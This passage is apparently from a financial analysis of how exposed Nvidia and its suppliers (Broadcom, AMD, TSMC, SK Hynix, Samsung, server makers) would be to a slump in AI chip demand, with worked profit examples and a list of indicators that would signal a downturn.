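Other suppliers are building capacity for Nvidia alone. In November, Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Kinsus plans to expand its capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. It expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and to have the extra capacity in the third quarter of 2028. If demand fell in 2027, Nvidia might no longer need the capacity Kinsus was still building, and Kinsus would presumably want compensation.

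### When a surplus becomes a charge

Under accounting rules, a company can't value its inventory at more than it expects to sell it for, and the same limit applies to orders it can't cancel. If the company expects to lose money on parts it has ordered, it must record the loss now, even if the parts arrive next year. Nvidia's liability for such losses, which it calls "excess inventory purchase obligations", was $2.1 billion in July.

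Nvidia's margins are so high that lower prices alone would rarely force it to take such a charge. Memory makers have much less room for prices to fall, as Micron's write-down showed. Nvidia's charges are mostly for parts that it holds or has ordered but doesn't expect to use.

The size and timing of a charge therefore depend on Nvidia's own sales forecast. Parts due in fiscal 2029 need no write-down as long as managers expect customers to want them by then. In the early quarters of a slump, operating income could roughly match the model's −34% or −54% rows, and managers would take the charge only once they stopped expecting a quick recovery. Auditors limit how long managers can delay it, but nobody can prove a three-year forecast wrong in its first six months.

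The charges are small in normal times. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded $784 million for inventory and $201 million for excess purchase obligations, together about 1% of revenue. In the first half of fiscal 2026, when it lost its Chinese market for the H20, it recorded $3.2 billion for inventory and $3.1 billion for excess purchase obligations, so nearly half of the total was for goods it had ordered but not yet received.

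Nvidia took a similar but smaller charge this year, of $0.4 billion, on the H200, a more powerful chip that the US government allowed it to sell in small amounts to some Chinese customers. The Chinese government restricted the sales, and demand dwindled.

A company can reverse a write-down that turns out to be too large. Nvidia reversed only $180 million, or 4%, of the H20 charge in the following quarter.

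Nvidia should be able to reuse more of its current orders. The commitments cover current and future products, and according to Kerravala the company has set its plans through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a further generation, Feynman, in 2028. It can use reserved foundry capacity for whichever chip it needs at the time. Parts already made for one generation are harder to reuse, and they lose value quickly once the next one is on sale.

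Nvidia's inventory is also shifting towards raw materials, which are more flexible than finished goods. Between January and July, raw materials rose from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion. The fall in finished goods is consistent with Nvidia's account of a shortage.

### Would it run out of cash?

Nvidia would almost certainly not run short of cash in a slump. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, mostly issued by the US Treasury. It owed $33.4 billion on its bonds, of which only $1 billion was due within a year. It could also borrow up to $25 billion by selling short-term debt through a commercial paper programme, which it had not yet used, though investors might be less willing to lend in a panic. Its shares in other companies would probably be a poor reserve in a slump.

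The larger cushion is the money Nvidia now returns to its shareholders, which came to $28.1 billion in the third quarter. About $6 billion of that was the dividend, so Nvidia spent about $22 billion on buying back shares, or $88 billion a year at that pace. The board has authorised another $227.3 billion of buybacks, but the company can stop them whenever it likes.

The table shows cash flow in a year when unit sales are down 30% and prices are down 20% throughout. It assumes that a third of the $390 billion falls due that year and that suppliers insist on full payment.

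| One bad year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating income before write-downs | 141 |
| Tax at 17% | −24 |
| Parts bought but not used | −49 |
| Property and equipment | −9 |
| Dividend | −24 |
| Left over | 35 |

The write-down doesn't appear in the table because it isn't a payment. Nvidia may not pay its suppliers until a year or more after the write-down reduces its profit.

Nvidia would have to cut buybacks by well over half but could keep its dividend. The $35 billion would also cover a bad year's payments for neoclouds' unsold capacity and customers' leases. Nvidia would probably have more than that to spend, at least at first, because it would still be collecting payment for the larger sales it made during the boom. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, though some of the weaker ones might not pay.

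### The scenarios against past slumps

In each earlier slump in which a supplier's revenue fell, its operating income fell by at least 77%. Applying those percentages to Nvidia would be misleading, because its operating margin is now higher than any of those companies' was. A fairer method is to calculate how much operating income each supplier lost per $100 of its earlier revenue, then subtract the same amount per $100 of revenue from Nvidia's third-quarter operating income.

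| Slump | Operating income lost per $100 of earlier revenue | Nvidia's operating income after the same loss, $ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001, before special charges | $23 | 51 | −35% |
| Nvidia, 2018–19 | $31 | 41 | −47% |
| Nvidia, 2022 | $33 | 40 | −49% |
| Micron, 2018–20 | $48 | 22 | −71% |
| Cisco, 2001, with its component charge | $57 | 11 | −85% |
| Micron, 2022–23 | $62 | 6 | −92% |

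On the same measure, the model's four scenarios cost Nvidia $22, $20, $36 and $53. A fall in volume alone is about as bad as Cisco's quarter excluding charges. A fall in both volume and price is slightly worse than either of Nvidia's slumps, and the last scenario is between Micron's two busts.

A fall of about half in Nvidia's operating income therefore has good precedents. A fall of 80% would need something closer to a memory-chip bust, with revenue down 44%. Nvidia's revenue fell by about 30% in both of its slumps. Its prices would have to drop much further than Cisco's did, while it also had too many parts. Rival accelerators make that more likely than it was for graphics cards, but it is still an extreme case.

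None of these slumps would have left Nvidia with an operating loss. But the table doesn't account for the risk from Nvidia's current commitments, which are larger relative to its sales than any supplier in the table is known to have made. In the scenario with lower volume and lower prices, a write-off of 9% of the $390 billion would wipe out the quarter's operating income.

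## How exposed are the other chip vendors and their suppliers?

Samsung's chip division earned slightly more than Nvidia in its latest quarter, and SK Hynix earned about four-fifths as much. Both make memory chips, and demand from AI data centres has pushed memory prices to record levels. Their profits could fall faster than Nvidia's because they own their factories and their products are easier to replace.

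The table shows each company's latest quarterly results, except AMD's, which are for the quarter to June 2026. The figures come from Broadcom (2026), AMD (2026), 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, and Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) and *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026). The won figures are converted at Xinhua's exchange rates.

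| | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating income, $ billion | Share of revenue linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 75% | 67% | 77.5 | 93% (data centres) |
| Broadcom | 29.6 | 69% | 54% | 16.0 | 56% (AI chips) |
| AMD | 11.5 | 54% | 17% | 2.0 | over half (data centres) |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 66% | 59% | 27.4 | 68% (high-performance computing) |
| SK Hynix | 78 | at least 80% | 80% | 62 | no comparable figure |
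| Samsung's chip division | 110 | at least 72% | 72% | 80 | no comparable figure |

The last column is only a rough guide, because AMD's data-centre revenue includes ordinary server processors and TSMC's high-performance computing category includes chips for PCs and networks.

Even AI's exact share of memory makers' sales would understate how much they depend on it. *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026) reports that memory prices rose for every use, led by servers. Phone makers pay more because AI servers take so much of the supply. If AI companies bought less, the price of memory for phones would fall too.

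### Why a factory owner's profit falls faster

Suppose a designer buys chips from a factory owner for $40 and sells finished accelerators for $100. Each keeps half of its revenue as operating income. Most of the factory owner's costs are for machines, buildings and staff, and stay the same however many chips it makes. Sales of accelerators then fall by 30%, and the designer orders 30% fewer chips.

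| $ | Designer, before | Designer, after | Factory owner, before | Factory owner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 | 40 | 28 |
| Costs that fall with volume | 40 | 28 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Fixed factory costs | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Operating expenses | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Operating income | 50 | 32 | 20 | 9.2 |

The designer's operating income falls by 36% and the factory owner's by 54%. Lower prices widen the gap. If the factory owner had charged 30% less from the start, its operating income would have been $8, and the same fall in volume would have cut it by 90%, to $0.80.

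TSMC's capital spending was $13.8 billion in the quarter to September, or 30% of its revenue. Broadcom, which leaves most manufacturing to others, spent $0.5 billion, less than 2% of its revenue.

### Who pays for the parts nobody needs?

In the example, the designer could cancel its order for the $12 of chips it no longer needed. The next table shows what happens under other agreements. The designer doesn't get back its $4 deposit on those chips.

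| Agreement | Designer loses | Factory owner loses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellable order | $18.00 | $10.80 | $28.80 |
| Cancellable order with a deposit | $22.00 | $6.80 | $28.80 |
| Binding order | $30.00 | nothing | $30.00 |

The designer bears the whole cost of the surplus under a binding order, the factory owner bears it under a cancellable one, and the two share it under a deposit. The total cost is nearly the same in each case because no contract restores the lost demand. It is slightly higher under a binding order because the factory owner spends $1.20 making chips that nobody will use.

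In 2025, American export controls stopped AMD from selling its MI308 accelerator to China. AMD reported $800 million of charges for inventory and related costs in one quarter. Nvidia took a larger loss of the same kind on its H20.

Nvidia's supply commitments therefore protect its suppliers to the extent that the commitments are firm orders, but only until the agreements end. A customer that pays in full for two years of unwanted parts may still have some left in the third year and order very little.

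### Broadcom's few customers

Broadcom helps large buyers, including Google and OpenAI, turn their own designs into custom accelerators, and it arranges the manufacturing. It also sells networking chips and business software. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter.

Broadcom has few fixed manufacturing costs, with depreciation of only $171 million in the quarter. Between the second and third quarters of its fiscal year, revenue rose by $7.4 billion and operating income by $5.2 billion, so it kept about 70 cents of each extra dollar as operating income. If it lost 30% of its AI chip revenue and the same ratio applied in reverse, operating income would fall by $3.5 billion, or 22%. Its software business, which brings in 30% of revenue, would limit the effect on profits.

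But a 30% fall is less meaningful for a company with only a handful of AI customers, since one of them could stop ordering altogether. Nvidia can offer a cancelled rack to another cloud company, but Broadcom can't sell Google's TPUs to Microsoft without Google's consent, and Microsoft's software would not be ready for them. Like Nvidia's H20, a custom accelerator is hard to sell to another buyer, so Broadcom needs firmer contracts than Nvidia does.

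Chip sales also depend on having data-centre sites to put the chips in. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company's multi-year forecast reflects the availability of sites, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports that Broadcom's shares came under pressure because its forecast for the next quarter was below what Wall Street expected, even though it implied that total revenue would nearly double in a year.

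Broadcom also has $59 billion of debt, mostly from buying other companies. It pays about $0.8 billion of interest a quarter, which it could afford even in a severe slump.

### AMD and OpenAI's warrants

AMD designs both accelerators and ordinary processors. It owns no chip factories, but a fall in volume would still hurt its profit more than TSMC's. In the quarter to June, it had gross profit of about $6.2 billion but operating income of only $2.0 billion, because research and other expenses took the rest. If all its sales fell by 30%, its operating income would fall by $1.9 billion, or more than nine-tenths. On AMD's adjusted figures, which leave out share awards and some costs of past acquisitions, the fall would be about 62%.

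The reason is that AMD has to develop a new generation of accelerators to compete with Nvidia's, but has only a tenth of Nvidia's revenue to pay for it. Rapid growth would spread the development costs over more sales, which helps explain the unusual terms AMD offered OpenAI.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights in stages as its purchases grow from 1 gigawatt to 6. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

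The warrants work like a discount that AMD gives in shares, and American accounting rules treat them that way. AMD therefore subtracts their estimated value at the time of the agreement from the revenue it reports as it delivers the chips. Nvidia pays cash for shares in OpenAI and can record its sales in full. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose its investment, while AMD would have given away shares only for equipment that OpenAI had already bought.

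However, the warrants give AMD little protection against a slump, because they reward OpenAI for buying chips but don't oblige it to. If demand for AI chips fell, AMD's share price would probably fall too, putting the later share-price targets out of reach. OpenAI would then have less reason to order from AMD just when AMD most needed the sales.

### TSMC's new factories

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Apple, so it loses little when one of them takes sales from another. But it still relies on a few companies. Its annual reports show that its ten largest customers accounted for 76% of revenue in 2024, up from 68% two years earlier. In 2025 the largest accounted for 19% and the second largest for 17%, according to TSMC. Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* (2026) identifies the largest as Nvidia and says that its purchases had doubled in a year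 and that it had overtaken Apple.

High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the latest quarter and smartphones only 21%, so phone makers could not fill the gap if AI companies cut their orders sharply. TSMC, which made chips for 534 customers in 2025, argues that its varied customers and products help to smooth out changes in demand and keep its factories full.

If three-quarters of TSMC's production costs are fixed, as in the example, a 30% fall in the volume of its high-performance computing chips would reduce its total revenue by 20% and its operating income by about 32%. Nvidia's operating income would fall by a similar percentage if Nvidia sold 30% fewer units, but in TSMC's case a third of the business would be unaffected.

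TSMC is also adding to its fixed costs. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC normally builds four or five factories at a time. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. If it spread both years' spending over five years, its annual depreciation would rise by about $27 billion, roughly what it now earns in a quarter. The actual increase would be lower because buildings last longer than five years.

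Those factories will open over several years. TSMC expects to start volume production at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027 and at an extra plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028. If AI orders fell in 2027, TSMC would have to equip new factories while older ones had spare capacity, or leave some of the new buildings empty. Wei told analysts in January that the spending made him nervous too, and that investing carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

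TSMC could survive a few bad years. At the end of September it had about $94 billion more cash than debt. It could also delay buying machines for unfinished buildings, and machines account for most of the cost of a modern chip factory.

### Memory makers and their new contracts

SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, from about 24 trillion won to 105 trillion. Its operating income rose from 11 trillion won to 83 trillion. About 90% of the extra revenue became profit, only because prices rose far more than costs.

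If SK Hynix's prices fell by half while its volumes and costs stayed the same, its operating income would drop by 63%, to 31 trillion won. If prices fell by 57%, as much as Micron's revenue fell in the bust of 2022–23, operating income would drop by 72%. SK Hynix would still be very profitable in both cases, and its prices would have to fall by about 80% before it made a loss.

Samsung is a much broader company, but its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the group's 107.4 trillion won in operating income. Memory accounted for 140.7 trillion of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue. The business that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won. Cheaper memory would reduce its costs, but its revenue was only 52 trillion won, so the savings could not make up for a large fall in memory profits. Micron sells little except memory.

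Memory makers now say that long contracts will make their profits steadier. SK Hynix has supply agreements, usually for five years, with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. The agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). They also keep prices within an agreed range and include deposits (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, takes this as evidence that the industry's boom-and-bust pattern is, for now, giving way to a business based on contracts and limited by supply.

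SK Hynix doesn't publish the price ranges in its contracts, but an example shows how much they could help. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, and market prices fall by 60%. Without contracts, its operating income falls from $80 to $20, or by 75%. If half of its output has a minimum price 30% below today's, revenue is $55 and operating income is $35, a fall of 56%.

The result also depends on customers honouring the agreement. A cloud company that could buy memory elsewhere for $40 would not want to pay $70. It might offer to extend the contract or buy more later in return for a lower price now, and SK Hynix would have to weigh the extra money from holding it to the contract price against the relationship with one of its largest customers. The deposits strengthen SK Hynix's position because it already has that cash.

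SK Hynix's managers told analysts that its memory for AI and servers was "effectively sold out" until 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. However, "sold out" here includes orders that the company is still negotiating. The demand figure may also be inflated, since customers have good reason to ask for more than they need during a shortage.

High prices also encourage customers to use less memory. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in an accelerator, is made of chips stacked in layers. According to 董, the press has reported that Nvidia is replacing some 12-layer stacks with eight-layer ones. SK Hynix replied that customers were spreading a limited supply over more accelerators, and that higher-capacity chips would make up for much of the change. That answer is reasonable while supply is short, but designers who have learned to manage with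 less memory may not use more again when it becomes cheap.

The companies are also building more capacity. SK Hynix plans to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027 and is preparing its first factory at Yongin, South Korea. It expects the shortage to last until 2030 because advanced memory takes more manufacturing steps and factories take years to build. Its managers argue that more factories won't necessarily add much supply. They may be right about the next year or two, but memory makers were also confident in 2018, shortly before prices collapsed.

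### Server makers

Server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Hon Hai resell accelerators at only a small mark-up. Their fixed costs are low compared with a chip factory's, so lower volume alone would not ruin them. Their main risk is being left with expensive stock that a customer no longer wants.

In the quarter to December 2025, Super Micro had sales of $12.7 billion and a gross margin of just over 6%, or about $0.8 billion of gross profit. It held $10.6 billion of inventory, and writing off 8% of that would have eliminated the quarter's gross profit. By contrast, Nvidia could cut its prices by 8% and still have a gross margin above 70%.

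Nvidia normally records a sale when the server maker takes delivery, so the server maker bears the first loss if a cloud company then cancels its order. The server maker could return the goods or get a price concession only if its contract allowed this or Nvidia wanted to preserve the relationship, as happened with unsold graphics cards in 2022.

### Would custom accelerators protect the industry's total profit?

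Suppose $60 of custom accelerators provides the same computing as $100 of Nvidia's, and each requires $25 of parts. Suppose also that the parts makers have the same cost structure as the factory owner in the earlier example and can expand if orders grow.

| $ | Nvidia | Custom, same computing | Custom, same budget | Nvidia, 40% less spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer spends | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
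| Parts makers' revenue | 25 | 25 | 41.7 | 15 |
| Designer's gross profit | 75 | 35 | 58.3 | 45 |
| Parts makers' operating income | 12.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| Combined profit | 87.5 | 47.5 | 79.2 | 48.5 |

If the buyer switches to custom accelerators and spends what it saves on more of them, the combined profit falls by 9%, and much of that profit moves from Nvidia to companies such as Broadcom, TSMC and SK Hynix. If the buyer keeps the savings instead, the combined profit falls by 46%, but the parts makers earn as much as before.

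While computing is scarce, buyers who switch to custom accelerators would probably spend most of the savings on more computing. The shift would then hurt Nvidia but largely preserve the industry's total profit. TSMC and the memory makers have little reason to care which design wins, as long as it uses their products.

When buyers cut their total spending by 40%, chip vendors and their suppliers all earn less, and the parts makers lose the most in proportion. Their operating income falls by 72%, from $12.50 to $3.50, because their factory costs stay the same. Shifting the remaining orders to custom accelerators would make little difference, since Broadcom also earns less when Google and OpenAI spend less.

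Owning shares in several of these companies, or supplying several of them, therefore offers less protection than it seems. They even share customers. OpenAI, for example, has plans or agreements for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, 10 gigawatts of its own chips made with Broadcom, 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and 2 gigawatts of Amazon's. At today's cost of $60 billion per gigawatt, those 30 gigawatts would cost $1.8 trillion, or about 36 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Custom chips should be cheaper and the plans run for years, but OpenAI would still have to grow enormously to carry out all its plans. If it can't, the four vendors will compete for the same limited budget.

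## Which indicators would show a downturn starting?

Money for AI chips comes from investors, lenders and paying users, passes through labs and cloud companies, and reaches Nvidia last. A downturn should therefore appear in borrowing costs, spending plans and rents for accelerators before it appears in Nvidia's sales. At the start of December 2026, the indicators closest to actual use are strong, because accelerator rents have risen and the largest cloud companies plan to spend more. The credit market, Nvidia's share price and the amount its customers owe show signs of weakness, but each sign has a plausible cause other than a downturn.

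The earliest indicators also give the most false alarms. Nvidia's revenue is much harder to misread, but it may not fall until the waiting list for its chips is gone, and by then Nvidia could have promised to buy another year's worth of parts.

### Borrowing costs and fundraising

Companies pay more interest on their bonds than governments do, and the gap widens when lenders become nervous. The gap can be tracked daily through bond prices, and the Bank of England comments on AI borrowers in its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report. The Bank's latest finding is that weaker borrowers linked to AI now pay a larger premium. This is a mild warning, as the strongest hyperscalers can still sell bonds in record amounts.

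Oracle is probably the most useful borrower to watch, since OpenAI accounts for about half of its backlog and its credit rating is one notch above junk. But the cost of insuring Oracle's bonds against default gave a false alarm in December 2025, when it reached its highest level since 2009 yet Nvidia's sales kept growing fast.

Investors can also buy this kind of insurance, called a credit default swap, on Nvidia's debt. *NVIDIA* (Dark Nakano, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, puts the five-year price in late November at about 121 basis points, or $1.21 million a year to insure $100 million of debt. The newsletter treats this as a sign of calm, but the price looks high for a company that Moody's rates one step below the top grade. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, it matches a default risk of 2% a year, or nearly 10% over five years. That is too high to be a sensible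 forecast, given how much cash Nvidia has. The price also includes a profit for the sellers, and some buyers may be pushing it up by using the insurance to protect themselves against a general fall in AI shares.

Nvidia's share price is even harder to interpret. By 20 November it had fallen 48% from its record. Jensen Huang had resigned eight days earlier, after what the board's chair called the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, as Kerravala reports. The shares then fell 14% in one day on news of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Neither event is strong evidence about demand. But the decline began about five weeks before Huang left, in the same week that investors learned OpenAI's revenue was lower than they had thought, so some of the fall may well reflect doubts about AI spending.

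Fundraising by the labs is a more direct test. Labs raise money in large, irregular rounds, so a few months without news mean little. It helps to know how long the money will last, because a lab that raises $40 billion and spends $4 billion a month more than it earns has to find new investors within ten months. A round that raises much less than the lab wanted, or is at a lower valuation than the previous round, would be a warning, especially if the lab then asks a cloud company for more time to pay.

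The latest large test of investors' willingness to fund AI companies went well. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI's next funding round will be more informative because its computing commitments are much larger than its revenue.

Nvidia's guarantees can hide trouble by keeping its customers' borrowing costs down. According to Dark Nakano, Colette Kress has signalled that Nvidia will be more disciplined about financing customers. If Nvidia does offer less support, neoclouds will probably pay more to borrow even if demand hasn't changed. Their borrowing costs would then be a better measure of what independent lenders think.

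### Spending plans

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta update their capex forecasts when they report quarterly results, in late January, April, July and October. The midpoints of their current forecasts add up to about $730 billion, though Microsoft's forecast covers the year to June 2027 and the others cover calendar 2026.

The spending increases hyperscalers plan for 2027 may not be enough for Nvidia. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion that year, 37% more than their current forecasts, but Nvidia expects its own revenue to grow by 75%. Hyperscalers buy 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products. If sales to them grew by 37%, sales to everyone else would have to grow by more than 120% to reach 75% overall. Hyperscalers could close part of the gap by spending more of their capex on chips and less on buildings, or by renting more from neoclouds, whose purchases Nvidia counts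 separately. Still, the forecasts due in January could rise by a third and leave Nvidia short of its target.

A single cut in a company's capital spending plans is weak evidence of a downturn. Microsoft's latest cut came from construction delays, not weaker demand. In late 2022 Meta expected to spend up to $39 billion in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion, saving on buildings and ordinary servers. Meta's cuts would have been a false warning, because the AI boom was starting and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue grew fivefold between January 2023 and January 2024.

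A cloud company's spending forecast can also rise because memory has become more expensive, so that the same number of racks needs a bigger budget. If two or more of the four companies cut their spending plans without citing construction delays, that would be a serious warning.

### Rents for old and new accelerators

The hourly price of renting a GPU is the closest thing to a market price for AI computing. Cloud companies publish list prices. Since May 2025, Silicon Data has also published a daily index of rental prices for the H100, the best-known Hopper GPU.

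Rents for both Hopper and Blackwell chips have been rising. Nvidia says rents for the B300 have risen by more than 60% since launch. Nvidia has an interest in quoting the best examples, but cloud companies have raised prices too. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of H200s, a later Hopper model, by about 15%.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 142% in fiscal 2025, which covers most of 2024, despite a fall in Hopper rents that looked alarming. Renting a Hopper H100 cost up to about $8 an hour in 2023, but many providers charged between $2 and $3 by late 2024. Amazon cut its standard H100 price by 44% in June 2025.

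The rent for an old GPU can fall even while demand is strong, because renters care about what they pay per unit of work. In the table, the new GPU does three times as much work per hour as the old one, so a renter who can get a new one would pay at most a third of its hourly rent for an old one.

| | New GPU, rent per hour | Old GPU, rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new GPU ships | | $3.00 |
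| New GPUs are easy to get | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| New GPUs are scarce | $9.60 | $3.20 |
| Demand weakens | $4.50 | $1.50 |

A fall in the rent for the newest generation of GPUs is a much better warning of a downturn than a fall for an older one. Weak demand lowers both rents, but the old GPU also loses a third of its rent when new GPUs are easy to get, even though customers may be using more computing than ever. When new GPUs are scarce, renters bid up both generations, as they have in 2026.

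Even a drop in GPU rents may not signal a downturn, since rents may fall for a few months if Nvidia delivers many racks at once and customers take time to fill them. Published rents are also volatile because short-term rentals are a small part of the market, as the large labs sign contracts for years. But these rents are still an early indicator, because a company with spare GPUs will offer them for short rentals before it cancels an order for more.

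Utilisation, the share of accelerators in use, is probably a worse indicator. Nvidia says that clouds are using all of its hardware, but no independent source publishes a comparable figure for the whole industry. A cloud company may also count a GPU as fully used because a lab is paying for it, even if the lab leaves it idle half the time.

Utilisation can also stay high in a glut. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. An owner who has already paid for the GPU would rather rent it out for 50 cents an hour than switch it off. So nearly every GPU could be in use even when rents are far too low to justify buying another.

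### Delivery times, memory prices and monthly sales

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how long customers wait, but its executives tell investors whether supply is limiting sales. They expect shortages to limit sales until at least January 2028. If the shortage ended much earlier, it could be because customers wanted fewer racks or because Nvidia had obtained more parts. Shipment growth would slow if demand had weakened, whereas extra parts would speed it up.

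Outsiders can make a similar check using memory prices. The research firm TrendForce publishes contract prices, which large buyers usually negotiate every quarter, and spot prices, which smaller buyers pay for immediate delivery. Spot prices tend to move first. In the summer of 2018, spot prices for DRAM fell below contract prices, and Micron's revenue began to drop a few months later. Today, contract prices are still rising, and Kress expects further increases in 2027.

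Memory prices are an inexact guide to AI demand. New factories could lower them while accelerator sales kept growing, and cheaper memory would help Nvidia's margin. The five-year agreements that SK Hynix and others have signed may also keep contract prices up for some time after customers need less memory.

Some of the most frequent figures come from Taiwan and South Korea, and they come out well before Nvidia's quarterly results. Taiwan's listed companies, including TSMC and the manufacturers that build servers for the hyperscalers, have to publish their revenue every month. South Korea's customs service publishes chip exports for the first 20 days of each month almost immediately. These figures also vary with holidays, exchange rates and product launches, so one bad month is weak evidence of a downturn. Three bad months in a row at several server makers would be stronger evidence, particularly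 if TSMC's sales were falling too.

### Nvidia's forecasts

Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter already reflects much of what the company knows about its orders. Nvidia forecast growth of 12% for the third quarter but only about 4% for the fourth, after allowing for the extra week.

That looks like a sharp slowdown, but part of it arises because Nvidia beat its third-quarter forecast by 7%, which raised the base for the next comparison. Weekly revenue still rises by 12% from one forecast to the next. According to secwatch.observer, the new forecast assumes no data-centre computing sales to China, so a change in export policy could raise revenue without any change in demand elsewhere.

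The clearest warning from Nvidia would be a forecast of lower weekly sales than in the latest quarter. The reason for the forecast would still matter, because a shortage of one component could delay shipments for a few weeks even if demand had not fallen.

### Unpaid bills, stock and promises

Nvidia's balance sheet can show problems that don't appear in its revenue, because a company may record a sale long before the customer pays. Each balance-sheet measure can be interpreted as either harmless or worrying.

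| Change | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Customers owe more | Longer payment terms, or many deliveries late in the quarter | Customers are short of money, or took goods before they needed them |
| Inventory rises | A new product is about to ship | Products are not selling |
| Customers pay less in advance | Nvidia has delivered what they paid for | They no longer pay to hold a place in the queue |
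| Inventory provisions rise | An old product is ending | Nvidia ordered too much |
| Supply commitments rise | Nvidia is securing scarce parts | Its forecast may be too high |

Days sales outstanding compares unpaid bills with revenue. In July 2026 customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or 60 days of sales at its quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) describes this as a jump from 45 days, after two years between 43 and 46.

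The increase was real but less unusual than that. Nvidia's November 2025 commentary, in the copy at Boardroom Alpha, gives 54 days for July 2025 and 53 for October. The figure for January 2026 works out at 51. The 45 days in April 2026 was therefore a low point, and the 60 days in July 2026 was about six days above the previous high.

Delivery dates alone can change days sales outstanding by about ten days. If every customer pays after half a quarter and sales are even, half of the quarter's revenue, or about 45 days' worth, is unpaid at the end. If 60% of sales come in the second half of the quarter, about 55 days' worth is unpaid, even though customers are taking no longer to pay. A product launch can easily shift sales this way.

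Tunguz suggests watching whether Nvidia's unpaid customer bills, measured in days of revenue, keep climbing. At October's revenue, 60 days would be $76 billion. Dark Nakano reports that Nvidia's cash from operations was $48.3 billion for the quarter, $17 billion less than its net income. Customers owed about $80 billion, or 63 days of revenue, if new unpaid bills explain nearly all of that gap, but the figure was back in the mid-50s if inventory explains more than half. These estimates are rough, because changes in tax and supplier bills also affect cash. Either way, Nvidia collected about 62 cents of cash per dollar of operating income, almost the same as in the first half of the year.

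Inventory days compare stock with the cost of goods sold. Nvidia's $31.6 billion of inventory in July equalled 119 days of cost, up from 115 in April. At July's ratio, it would have had about $38 billion in October. Part of July's stock was for the coming launch of Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion of revenue in the next quarter, according to Shilov. At Nvidia's average margin, those sales used about $5 billion of parts. If Nvidia already had all of those parts in July, they accounted for 19 of the 119 days.

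The type of inventory also matters. Finished goods fell from about 47 days of cost of sales in January to 26 in July, so unsold racks were not building up. But a surplus of parts can be costly too, as Cisco found in 2001.

A write-down can make inventory days look better just as conditions worsen. It reduces the value of the stock and, because Nvidia includes the charge in cost of revenue, increases the figure that the stock is divided by. After the H20 charge in April 2025, Nvidia's inventory appeared to cover 59 days. With the charge excluded from that quarter's costs, the same stock would have covered 80 days.

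Inventory provisions have stayed small. Game Industry Library (2025) gives a figure of $378 million for the quarter ending October 2025, which was 0.7% of revenue. In the quarter ending July 2026, provisions were 0.8% of revenue, or about 1% including unneeded orders.

Customers' advance payments equalled 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, which supports the claim that buyers are competing for supply. If these payments nearly stopped while Nvidia still described a long waiting list, the list would be less reliable evidence of demand.

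Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its forecast sales. The table divides the commitments by the weekly cost of goods implied by Nvidia's revenue and margin forecasts for the next quarter.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments, $ billion | Forecast revenue for next quarter, $ billion | Weeks of forecast cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 65 | 40 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 108 | 129 |
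| October 2026 | 390 | 130 | 147 |

Most of the increase relative to sales came before August. The number of weeks measures how much a slump would hurt Nvidia, but it doesn't predict one, because Nvidia signs these agreements when it is confident. Rising commitments combined with a falling sales forecast would be the worrying sign.

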